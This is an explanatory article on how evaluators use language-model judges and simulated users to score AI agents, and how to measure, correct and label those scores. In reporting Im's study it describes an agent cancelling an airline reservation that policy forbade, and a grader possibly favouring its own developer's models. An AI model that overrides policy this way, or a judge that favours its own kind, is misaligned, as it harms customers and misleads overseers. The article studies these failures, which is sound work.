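# Labelling, weighting and retiring model-judge scores in AI evaluation

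## What model judges and simulated outcomes stand in for

The *target outcome* is what evaluators want to know about how well an AI system does its job, such as whether a customer-service system solved customers' problems. A *real measurement* is an observation of that outcome itself, made by a program that inspects the result or a qualified person who examines it, or taken from a record of what happened. A *real label* is a real measurement of a single case, such as one conversation.

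Evaluators often have few or no real labels, so many use a *model judge*, a large language model that grades, compares or predicts results in place of a real measurement. The *raw judge score* is the share of cases that the judge passes, before any correction. It is a *proxy*, meaning a quantity used in place of the target outcome. On a chart, a raw judge score of 80% looks the same as a measured success rate of 80%.

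### Why evaluators use model judges

Model judges and simulated outcomes are usually used to save money and time, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, gives both reasons. The savings can be large. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations on τ2-bench, a public test for AI agents, which are language models that call software tools to read and change data. Generating and judging all of them cost about 88 dollars in model fees, or four cents each. Two people labelled only 120 of the conversations. They read the company policy, the transcript and the agent's actions, and then met to settle the 62 on which they had disagreed.

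Some outcomes also arrive late. In an example about a support agent, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) counts a problem as truly resolved if the customer was not handed to a human and did not get in touch again within seven days. A team cannot confirm a resolution until those seven days have passed, however much it spends. Other outcomes are never observed. If a team drops a new version of its agent because the judge scored it badly, no customer uses that version, and the team never learns how it would have performed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) lists user satisfaction, expert judgement and business results among the outcomes that teams replace with judge scores because measuring them is expensive.

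### Grading, playing the user and predicting

Evaluators give language models three rather different jobs.

Model judges most often grade finished results. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) describes a judge that receives an agent's instructions, the conversation and the log of tool calls. The judge returns a verdict on the task (success, failure, partial success, correct transfer, or correct recognition that the request was out of scope), a yes or no on whether the agent made up an action, and five ratings from 1 to 5. A pass can therefore depend on several judgements and a chosen threshold. Here, a fixed rule requires a verdict of success, correct transfer or correct out-of-scope recognition, a rating of at least 4 for following the workflow, and no made-up action.

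A model can also play the customer. In *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of the test that Im used, a language model with a hidden written instruction talks to the agent as a *simulated user*, and a program then compares the database with the correct final state. The program's check is exact, but no real customer took part in the conversation, so the result is a *simulated outcome*, meaning any result for which a model supplied the interaction, the verdict or both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, treat playing the user and grading the agent as separate roles, because a model may resemble people in only one of them.

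The third job is predicting something that has not happened yet. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked how large each effect would be, using only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect of the other papers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, predicted effects less directly, by having a model answer survey experiments as if it were a sample of Americans and computing the effect from the simulated answers. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studies the same substitution for A/B tests, online experiments in which a company shows different versions to randomly chosen users,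 and warns that long-term outcomes make it harder still.

The distinction matters because graders, simulated users and forecasts need different checks. Testing a grader requires real labels on the conversations it graded. Testing a simulated user requires comparing it with real people who attempt the same tasks. Testing a forecast requires either waiting for the event or having the model forecast a similar past event that it has not seen.

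### One conversation and five measurements

Im describes a conversation in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the exchange ends politely.

The model judge, which has the transcript and the log of actions but no policy document, passes the conversation. An expert with the policy in hand would fail it. The database check fails it too, because the final records differ from the correct ones. Im adds a very simple program check that compares two facts, whether the task called for a change to the data and whether a change took place, and this catches the forbidden cancellation as well. (It would not notice a permitted change with the wrong content, such as a new booking on the wrong date.)

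The customer in Im's test was a language model, so no person reported whether the agent had solved the problem. A person who made the same request would have got the cancellation they wanted, and might well have said that it had. When Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, the participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those that passed it. They were role-playing and had no money at stake, so the figures are better evidence that people's ratings differ from database checks than of how an airline's own customers would answer.

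The agent's result may change again a month later. If the airline refuses the refund, the customer writes back and the contact log shows a repeat contact. If the airline absorbs the loss, the customer does not write back, and the agent scores well on repeat contacts.

| Measurement | What it draws on | Question it answers directly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge verdict | Transcript and log of actions | What would this judge answer? | Whether policy allowed the action |
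| Expert rating | Transcript, actions and policy | Would a qualified reviewer approve? | What the customer did afterwards |
| Database check | Final records | Are the records as the answer key prescribes? | Other valid solutions; how the exchange felt |
| Customer's report | The customer's experience on the day | Was the customer satisfied? | Policy breaches; trouble that surfaces later |
| Repeat contact within a month | The company's contact log | Did the customer have to come back? | Customers who gave up or left |

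Each row can serve as a proxy for the next. A team that cannot afford experts uses a judge to guess what they would conclude. A live service has no answer key for its database, so it relies on expert ratings instead. Correct records are a sign that the customer is satisfied, which is in turn a sign that they will not need to come back. Each of these steps is reasonable but can fail, as the cancelled reservation shows.

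What counts as "ground truth" depends on the question. If a company wants to know whether its expert reviewers would sign off on an agent's replies, their ratings measure the target outcome directly. If it wants to know whether customers came back, the same ratings are proxies, however careful the experts were. Researchers also define ground truth differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as correct if humans judge it correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) refers to an expensive "oracle", such as a human expert. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the oracle was itself a language model, GPT-5. This is a fair way to test whether a statistical method can recover an expensive score from a cheap one, but it provides no evidence about whether users were satisfied.

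Companies face the same choice. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines a system that counts an issue as resolved if the agent gave a resolution and the customer acknowledged it, with an "okay" or a "thanks", before the call ended. That definition suits a judge because everything needed to apply it is in the transcript, and the forbidden cancellation would very likely meet it. At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues tuned judges to match the majority vote of three operations analysts (*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026). They then tracked deployed AI agents with a customer survey and the share of requests resolved without a human. They point out that these two measures can conflict, because an agent that hands difficult cases to people can raise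 its survey score while resolving fewer requests itself. Both measures record what happened, but a company still has to decide which one it wants to know about.

### Bias and sampling error

Once the target outcome is settled, measuring the judge's error requires a *calibration set*, meaning cases that have both a judge verdict and a real label. The invented example below has 200 conversations.

| | Problem truly solved | Problem truly unsolved |
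|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 30 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly good cases that the judge passes, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad cases that it fails, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. *Youden's J* is their sum minus one, or 0.60. It measures how well the verdicts separate good cases from bad, because it equals the gap between the judge's pass rate on good cases (90%) and on bad ones (30%). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that passes everything (sensitivity 1, specificity 0).

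If this judge grades 1,000 new conversations from an agent that truly solves half of its cases, it passes 450 of the 500 solved ones and, on average, 150 of the 500 unsolved ones. The raw judge score is 60%, but the true rate is 50%. The ten-point difference is *bias*, the average amount by which an estimate misses its target, which repeating the exercise does not reduce. Bias depends on the agent as well as on the judge. Lee and colleagues, who use the same two error rates as an illustration, show that it is zero when the agent truly solves 75% of its cases, because wrong passes and wrong fails then cancel out. Above that point the raw score is too low, so an agent that solves 90% of its cases would score 84%.

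*Sampling error* is the other way to be wrong. It is the chance difference that comes from looking at some cases and not at all of them, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. Evaluators usually express it as a 95% *confidence interval*, a range from a procedure that would include the right value in about 95 of 100 repetitions if chance were the only source of error. For a raw judge score of 60% on n cases, the simplest version is

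60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

With 50 judged conversations, the interval runs from 46% to 74%, wide enough to include the true 50%. With 1,000 conversations it runs from 57% to 63%, and with 10,000 from 59% to 61%. The extra verdicts make the estimate more precise, but it stays near 60%. A hundred real labels on the same agent would give an interval extending about ten points either side of the estimate, but the estimates would centre on 50%. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, 95% intervals around raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

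Im's judge gave the same verdict on a second reading in 98.2% of conversations. This shows that its verdicts are stable but not that they are correct, since a judge that passed every polite conversation would also be perfectly stable.

Real labels let evaluators estimate and remove the bias, but they add sampling error. The sensitivity of 0.90 above was estimated from 100 solved cases, and the same simple formula gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Lee and colleagues point out that even an unlimited supply of judged cases would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes only from the size of the calibration set.

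### When qualified people disagree

All of this takes the real labels as correct. When the label is a person's opinion, that is a strong assumption.

Im's two annotators (the author and a product manager from the same organisation) had the same policy document and the same transcripts. On whether the agent had complied with the policy, they agreed at first in 65% of cases. They then met and fixed a criterion, that a conversation complies if its final state does, whatever missteps the agent corrected on the way. After that they agreed in 74%. Much of this is less than it looks, because both now answered "compliant" most of the time, and two people who do so will often coincide by luck. Cohen's κ is a measure that allows for this:

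κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For policy compliance, κ was 0.306, which implies chance agreement of about 63%. It was 0.477 for whether the agent was right to change the data or leave it alone, and 0.686 for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Some of the disagreement about policy compliance was evidently over what the question meant, and the new criterion resolved that part by specifying one meaning. The annotators resolved the rest by discussion. The final label in those cases is the one two people agreed on, and another pair might have agreed on a different one.

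*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. All six raters gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. Six people using a five-point scale will seldom all agree, so that figure alone proves little, but the scores spanned two points or more on 45–50% of the messages, depending on the criterion. He, Shan and colleagues call it a "ground-truth illusion" to treat the median of such scores as the one correct answer. A model judge whose score differs from the median may have given a rating that some of the raters would defend.

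Suppose 60% of all qualified reviewers would pass a certain reply and the rest would fail it. A panel of three drawn at random from them, deciding by majority, passes it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so about one panel in three would fail it. A judge that always matched the majority of all reviewers would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of such replies, and nothing in the calibration set would show that the labels were at fault.

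Larger panels reduce this kind of noise, but they do not help if the panel is measuring something else. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) examined 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1, so a check for noisy raters would have passed both. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. This is only one dataset, and the experts had seen one another's first scores while the crowdworkers worked alone, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the same judge can look good or useless depending on which panel it is compared with, and its measured sensitivity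 and specificity can shift in the same way.

A label from people therefore measures what a certain kind of reviewer, given certain instructions, concludes under a certain voting rule, which is narrower than "quality". If that conclusion is the target outcome, disagreement among reviewers is part of the result, and the share who would pass a reply can be a better target than a yes or no. If the target is whether the airline's policy allowed the cancellation, or whether the customer wrote again, evaluators can often check a rule or a contact log instead of taking a vote.

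## How far judge verdicts and simulated users differ from real results

Researchers compare a model's results with real ones on the same cases to measure how far they differ. A judge and a program grade the same conversations, or a simulated user and a person attempt the same task. The findings vary widely. One judge did hardly better than a rule that passes every case, while another ranked recommender systems far more accurately than the usual test did.

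### Consistent judges and correct judges

AI agents attempted each of 90 airline and retail tasks 24 times, producing Im's 2,160 conversations. The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. It read each conversation twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but its final verdict matched the database check in only 56.2% of cases.

Im's counts show where the judge and the check differed:

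| | Database check passes | Database check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 |

If the database check measures the target outcome, the judge's sensitivity is 1,136 / 1,153, or 0.99. Its specificity is 78 / 1,007, or 0.08, so Youden's J is only about 0.06. The raw judge score is 96%, but the real success rate is 53%. The judge agreed with the database check 56% of the time, only about three percentage points more than if it had passed every conversation unread.

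The database check can also be wrong, so Im compared both it and the judge with the labels that two people had settled on for 120 conversations, weighted to represent the full set. The database check agreed with the people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 82% of cases, and the judge agreed in 58%. Passing every conversation would have given 57% agreement. The judge wrongly passed 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed 2%.

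In 11 of the 120 conversations, the people confirmed that the agent had changed data it should have left alone, as with the cancelled reservation. The judge passed all 11. It also passed a retail conversation with the opposite mistake. A safeguard that Im had added blocked an order change the customer was entitled to, because the extract it received left out the order's status, and the conversation ended politely without the change.

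Asking this judge more often would not help much, because it nearly always repeated the same mistake.

### Agreement with professional experts

A judge did better on much longer work in OpenAI's study *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers then trained a grader, built on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons for 220 of the tasks.

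They scored each comparison as 1 if the grader or expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one piece of work is then

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|,

averaged over all pieces. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

The gap is only five points, but calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, because a tie earns half a point whenever an expert has a clear preference. Measured from 50%, the grader achieved about three quarters of the agreement that experts had with one another (15.7 points out of 20.8). That is far better than Im's main judge did, although an agreement rate does not show in which direction the grader errs.

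The figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was likely to grade badly. Some needed internet access, which the grader lacked, and others needed software it could not run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

### A judge that did better than the usual test

Recommender systems choose items, such as videos, for each user. Developers usually test a new one by hiding part of each user's history and counting how many of the hidden items it recommends. But the history covers only items the user came across. If the new system recommends something the user would have loved but never saw, the test counts it as a miss.

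In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a model judge instead of the hidden items to score recommendations. The judge read descriptions of a user's past choices and decided whether each recommended item was a match. The researchers checked its verdicts on two datasets with unusually complete feedback. In one, about 1,400 users had left feedback on each of 3,300 videos. In the other, 290 shoppers had each rated 16 randomly chosen items of clothing.

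The researchers ranked fewer than ten recommender systems using the judge and using the usual test, then compared each order with the one that the full feedback gave. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. When they counted good videos among each system's top 20, the correlation was 0.86 for the judge and 0.26 for the usual test. For the top three items of clothing, it was 0.93 for the judge and 0.24 for the usual test. The judge's lowest correlation was 0.38, for the top ten items of clothing, where the usual test's was −0.17. The judge had the higher correlation on every measure and list length the researchers tried.

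These are real users' responses, so the result is good evidence in the judge's favour, but it has limits. With so few systems, a couple of swaps in the order can change the correlation a lot, and the usual test was a weak baseline for comparison. The full feedback is also a proxy for what people like, since a video counted as a good recommendation if the user had watched it at least twice. Ranking systems is also easier than measuring how good each one is, because a judge that scores every system too high by the same amount can still put them in the right order.

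### What makes a judge more reliable

One condition is that the judge has the evidence it needs. When Que and colleagues gave their judge 30% of each shopper's history, one of its rank correlations fell from 0.76 to 0.55. With 10%, only one or two items, it fell to −0.33. Model size mattered less. Every judge they tried, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, did better than the usual test.

For agents that change data, the evidence a judge lacks is often the final state of the records. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) proposes a test for settings without a working database, in which one model tracks that state and another judges the result. The tracked state is more relevant evidence than a polite end to the conversation, but the tracking model can make mistakes.

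Giving judges more evidence does not always help. Im gave three judges the full transcripts of the 120 labelled conversations, with and without the airline's or shop's policy document. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a much stronger model than the other two. The table also includes Im's simple program check.

| Judge or check | Agrees with people on the task | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
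|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 39% | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 39% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 33% | 5% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 34% | 4% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 13% | 13% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 42% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program check | 77% | 22% | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 82% | 7% | 11% | 0 | 9 |

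The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it caught every forbidden change and also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had approved on every question. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score would be 42 points too low, while GPT-4.1 mini's would be nearly 40 points too high.

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong passes and wrong fails almost exactly cancelled out, so its raw score would be about right even though more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. That score might be good enough for a team that only wanted the average, but the verdicts would be too unreliable for finding the conversations that went wrong.

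A reference answer helped more reliably. The only one the simple program check needs is whether each task should end in a change to the data. With it, the check caught all 11 forbidden changes, and none of the six judge set-ups agreed with people significantly more often than the check did. It wrongly passed 22% of conversations, mostly ones in which a permitted change had the wrong content. Im did not give any judge the reference answer, so the study does not show how well a model would use one. A live service would also need a written reference answer for each type of request.

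Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and all three judges came from OpenAI. Still, the difference between the first and last judge set-ups is too large to be due to chance.

Strict instructions can help a judge on one measure and hurt it on another, so evaluators have to test their effect for each judge and each measure. Que and colleagues told their judge to reject an item unless the evidence clearly supported a match. When they removed this rule, one rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.38, but another rose from 0.52 to 0.62.

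Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the less capable models, both between the grader and the experts and among the experts themselves. Weak work is easy to tell from a professional's. Experts preferred the work of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader could agree with them most of the time by always choosing the professional's work. The choices become harder as models approach professional quality, so a judge validated on an older model's work may do worse on a newer model's.

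Some questions are hard to judge however good the agent is. One is whether the agent complied with policy, which Im's two annotators also found hard to agree on. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched their final labels in 69% of cases, and none of the automatic methods in Im's main comparison, including the database check, did better than that.

The last condition is that the judge and the system it grades come from the same developer. GDPval's grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another when it graded models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. This explanation is reasonable, but their agreement formula does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores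 that are too low, so low agreement does not show that the grader was too generous to OpenAI models. Im's agents, simulated customer and judges also all came from OpenAI, which may have contributed to the wrong passes there, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect.

A judge that scores one company's models slightly too high can change the ranking even if its overall agreement looks good. A team comparing models from several companies should therefore check its judge on each company's outputs separately.

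### Agents succeed more often with simulated users

In all of these comparisons, different graders score the same work. Replacing a real user with a simulated one changes the work, because the agent responds to what the user writes.

Zhou and colleagues compared people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same database check. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with some of the best of them. It did worse with four models specially trained to behave like users or like people, but the researchers attributed this to those models' difficulty following the task instructions.

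Judging from the transcripts, simulated customers seem easier to serve partly because they write fuller messages. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later could not say which order it was. The simulated user answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight. Simulated users were also more likely to suggest another approach when something went wrong, while people repeated themselves or complained.

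An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by three or four points, so chance may account for some of the gap. Even so, a team that updates its simulator between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in its agent.

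Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than simulated ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, and the user alone in 40% and 62%, respectively. Developers who study only simulated failures will find many faulty actions to fix, but they may miss the misunderstandings that cause problems for real customers.

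Both studies used people playing a part instead of actual customers. Zhou and colleagues also used a GPT-5 judge to remove participants who had not played their part properly. This was sensible, and in a trial an author's labels supported 34 of the 36 conversations the judge accepted. But the remaining participants may have been more orderly than a company's usual customers.

### Errors that cancel out in the average

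A simulated user can give almost the right overall success rate but the wrong rate for most kinds of task. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on 18 retail tasks. To choose them, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks from each of six levels of agent success (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). They asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt four tasks each.

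They then calculated a *calibration error*, the average gap between simulated and human results at each level:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulatorᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time, a gap of 30.8 points. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed 39.0% with people, a gap of 21 points in the other direction.

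| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the average success rate with the simulator was 50%, close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. At a given level of difficulty, the two rates typically differed by nearly 12 points, but the errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out in the average.

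Part of the calibration error probably comes from sorting tasks on only five runs each. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the "always fails" group. People will then seem to do surprisingly well on that task, even if the simulator was realistic. The reverse happens in the "always succeeds" group.

This cannot easily explain the difference between dialects, because every group attempted tasks from the same sorted set. The agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator also predicted their results less accurately. The gap in success remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%),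 although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

A company could correct the overall average and still be wrong about some of its customers. It would notice only if it had real results for each group it cares about.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues' *User-Sim Index* is a score from 0 to 100, the unweighted average of six comparisons between simulated users and people. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success at different levels of difficulty, much as Seshadri and colleagues do, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulated users and people give the agent.

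For each behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, the researchers calculate

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the match is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical values would give 100. The researchers then average the matches within each of the four behavioural components.

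The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. The table compares its score with the human score, which comes from comparing separate groups of participants with each other.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success by difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
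| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Most of the gap comes from communication style and ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 was within four points of people on the agent's success, which is what many evaluators want to know. GPT-4o came closer, at 90.4, but its index was only 71.2 because its communication style was so unlike people's. A team should therefore choose a simulator by the component that matters to it, and Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the components separately.

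The ratings component shows that a model's bias can depend on the question. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than they did for being human-like, on a scale with only three options. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, the opposite of Im's main judge. The two studies used different models, questions and standards, so neither result necessarily holds for another judge.

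Instructions alone may not make a simulator behave more like a person. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error in predicting the agent's success rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one attempt with one model, but it suggests that a new prompt should not be judged by whether its conversations look more natural.

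### Checks that miss faulty simulators

Scores like the User-Sim Index are only useful if they fall when a simulator is bad. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested this by deliberately breaking simulators. The team had GPT-5.6 Terra play the user in new versions of real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. They paired each sound version with one in which the simulated user had one of ten faults, including pursuing the wrong goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent.

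The researchers tried four existing sets of checks and counted a fault as detected if at least one score in the set reliably fell. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. The fourth set, adapted from the User-Sim Index, detected none. The team used only the behavioural part of that index, and on a very different kind of task from the customer service it was designed for, so this result is not a fair test of the whole index.

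All four sets missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and their ranking. Each conversation could still look realistic, which is probably why checks on style, goals and consistency did not detect the problem. Favouritism is one of the most damaging faults a simulator could have when it is used to decide which agent is better.

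Some checks scored faulty simulated users above sound ones. The researchers compared groups of simulated users told to approve broken work with groups given no such instruction, and even VISTA's best score ranked the sound group higher only about 1% of the time. A team that used this score to select simulators would have kept the ones that approved broken work.

The researchers' own set of checks found all ten faults. To detect favouritism, it ranks the agents by how often simulated users accept or reject their work, and compares this with a ranking from real users' reactions. This comparison requires real-user data on several agents. In this study, a model judge labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias in its labels could affect both rankings.

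The new checks also miss some faults. They were unlikely to detect favouritism when only a tenth of the conversations were faulty. Their measures of overall behaviour did not penalise simulated users for stopping early, because simulated users without planted faults talked for longer than real people do, and stopping early made the length of their conversations more realistic. The same team designed both the faults and the checks, so a perfect score on these ten faults is weak evidence that the checks would catch faults nobody has thought to plant.

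## How to label judged, simulated and measured results

Im's model judge passed 96% of the 2,160 conversations, and the database check passed 53%. A language model played the customer in all of them, so a report writer could correctly label either figure "simulated". Readers would learn from that label that a model took part in the conversations, but not whether the model judge or the database check scored them.

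### Who took part and who gave the verdict

The table below sorts evaluations by both questions. In a *fixed test*, the system receives a written task and submits its work without interacting with a user. A *reference answer* is a correct answer, prepared in advance, that a judge can compare with the system's answer. Three of the fixed tests appear in the form used by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new language models and publishes its grading methods.

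| Interaction | Verdict from a program | Verdict from a person | Verdict from a model with a reference answer | Verdict from a model without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | People attempt τ-bench tasks; database check | The same people rate the agent | (none) | GPT-5.1 rates the same conversations |
| Simulated user | τ-bench; database check | Im's 120 labelled conversations | (none) | Im's main judge |
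| Fixed test | Terminal-Bench 4.0: each task has its own tests | GDPval: experts compare finished work | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 exam questions with known answers | GDPval-AA: a judge picks the better of two pieces of work |

Changing the row or column can change the result a great deal. The 43-point gap between Im's two figures comes from a change of column, and the higher success rates that Zhou and colleagues found with most simulated users come from a change of row. Benchmarks with similar names can also belong in different columns. GDPval-AA takes its 220 tasks from GDPval but replaces the experts with one of three judge models, which compares one model's work with another's.

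The categories are still broad. "Real person" covers both a paying customer and a paid participant with nothing at stake. A human verdict can come from the user or an expert. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines user and expert verdicts.

Many judges also fall between the last two columns, because they have a *rubric*, a list of criteria that good work should meet, instead of a full answer. A label should therefore state what the judge saw. In GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long professional documents, the judge sees the question, the system's answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. In another test, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis instructs the judge to check that citations are present and specific, but not whether the cited sources support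 the claims, so work with specific but wrong citations could pass.

Forecasts need their own label. They do not fit in the table because the model predicts a result without seeing any interaction. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had a model look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real A/B test.

### A complete record

Official guidance covers much of what evaluators should record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It advises evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample, keep the logs of both the judge and the tested model, and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and scoring settings.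 It does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments on the guide until 31 March 2026, and the international document still refers to the draft.

The record below applies this advice to the hypothetical judge from earlier, which passed 60% of 1,000 conversations although the agent had solved only half.

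| Field | Entry | What readers could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60% | How precise the estimate is |
| Target outcome | An engineer who checks the account finds the reported fault fixed | Whether "success" means fixed, approved or satisfied |
| Source of interaction | 1,000 conversations with real customers, chosen at random from September 2026 | Whether the agent faced customers, paid participants or a model |
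| Source of verdict | Model judge without a reference answer; saw the transcript and the log of actions | What evidence the verdict rests on |
| Judge | Model A, version of 1 July 2026, default settings, prompt 2.1 | Whether another score came from the same judge |
| Calibration set | 200 conversations from August 2026: 100 with the fault fixed, 100 without | How much real evidence there is, and how old it is |
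| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), specificity 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) | Which kind of mistake the judge makes more often |
| Correction | Raw judge score of 60%, adjusted for both error rates | How far the published value is from the judge's own |
| Status | Corrected | How the value came about |

The interval is more than three times as wide as the one around the raw score, because it includes the uncertainty in the two error rates.

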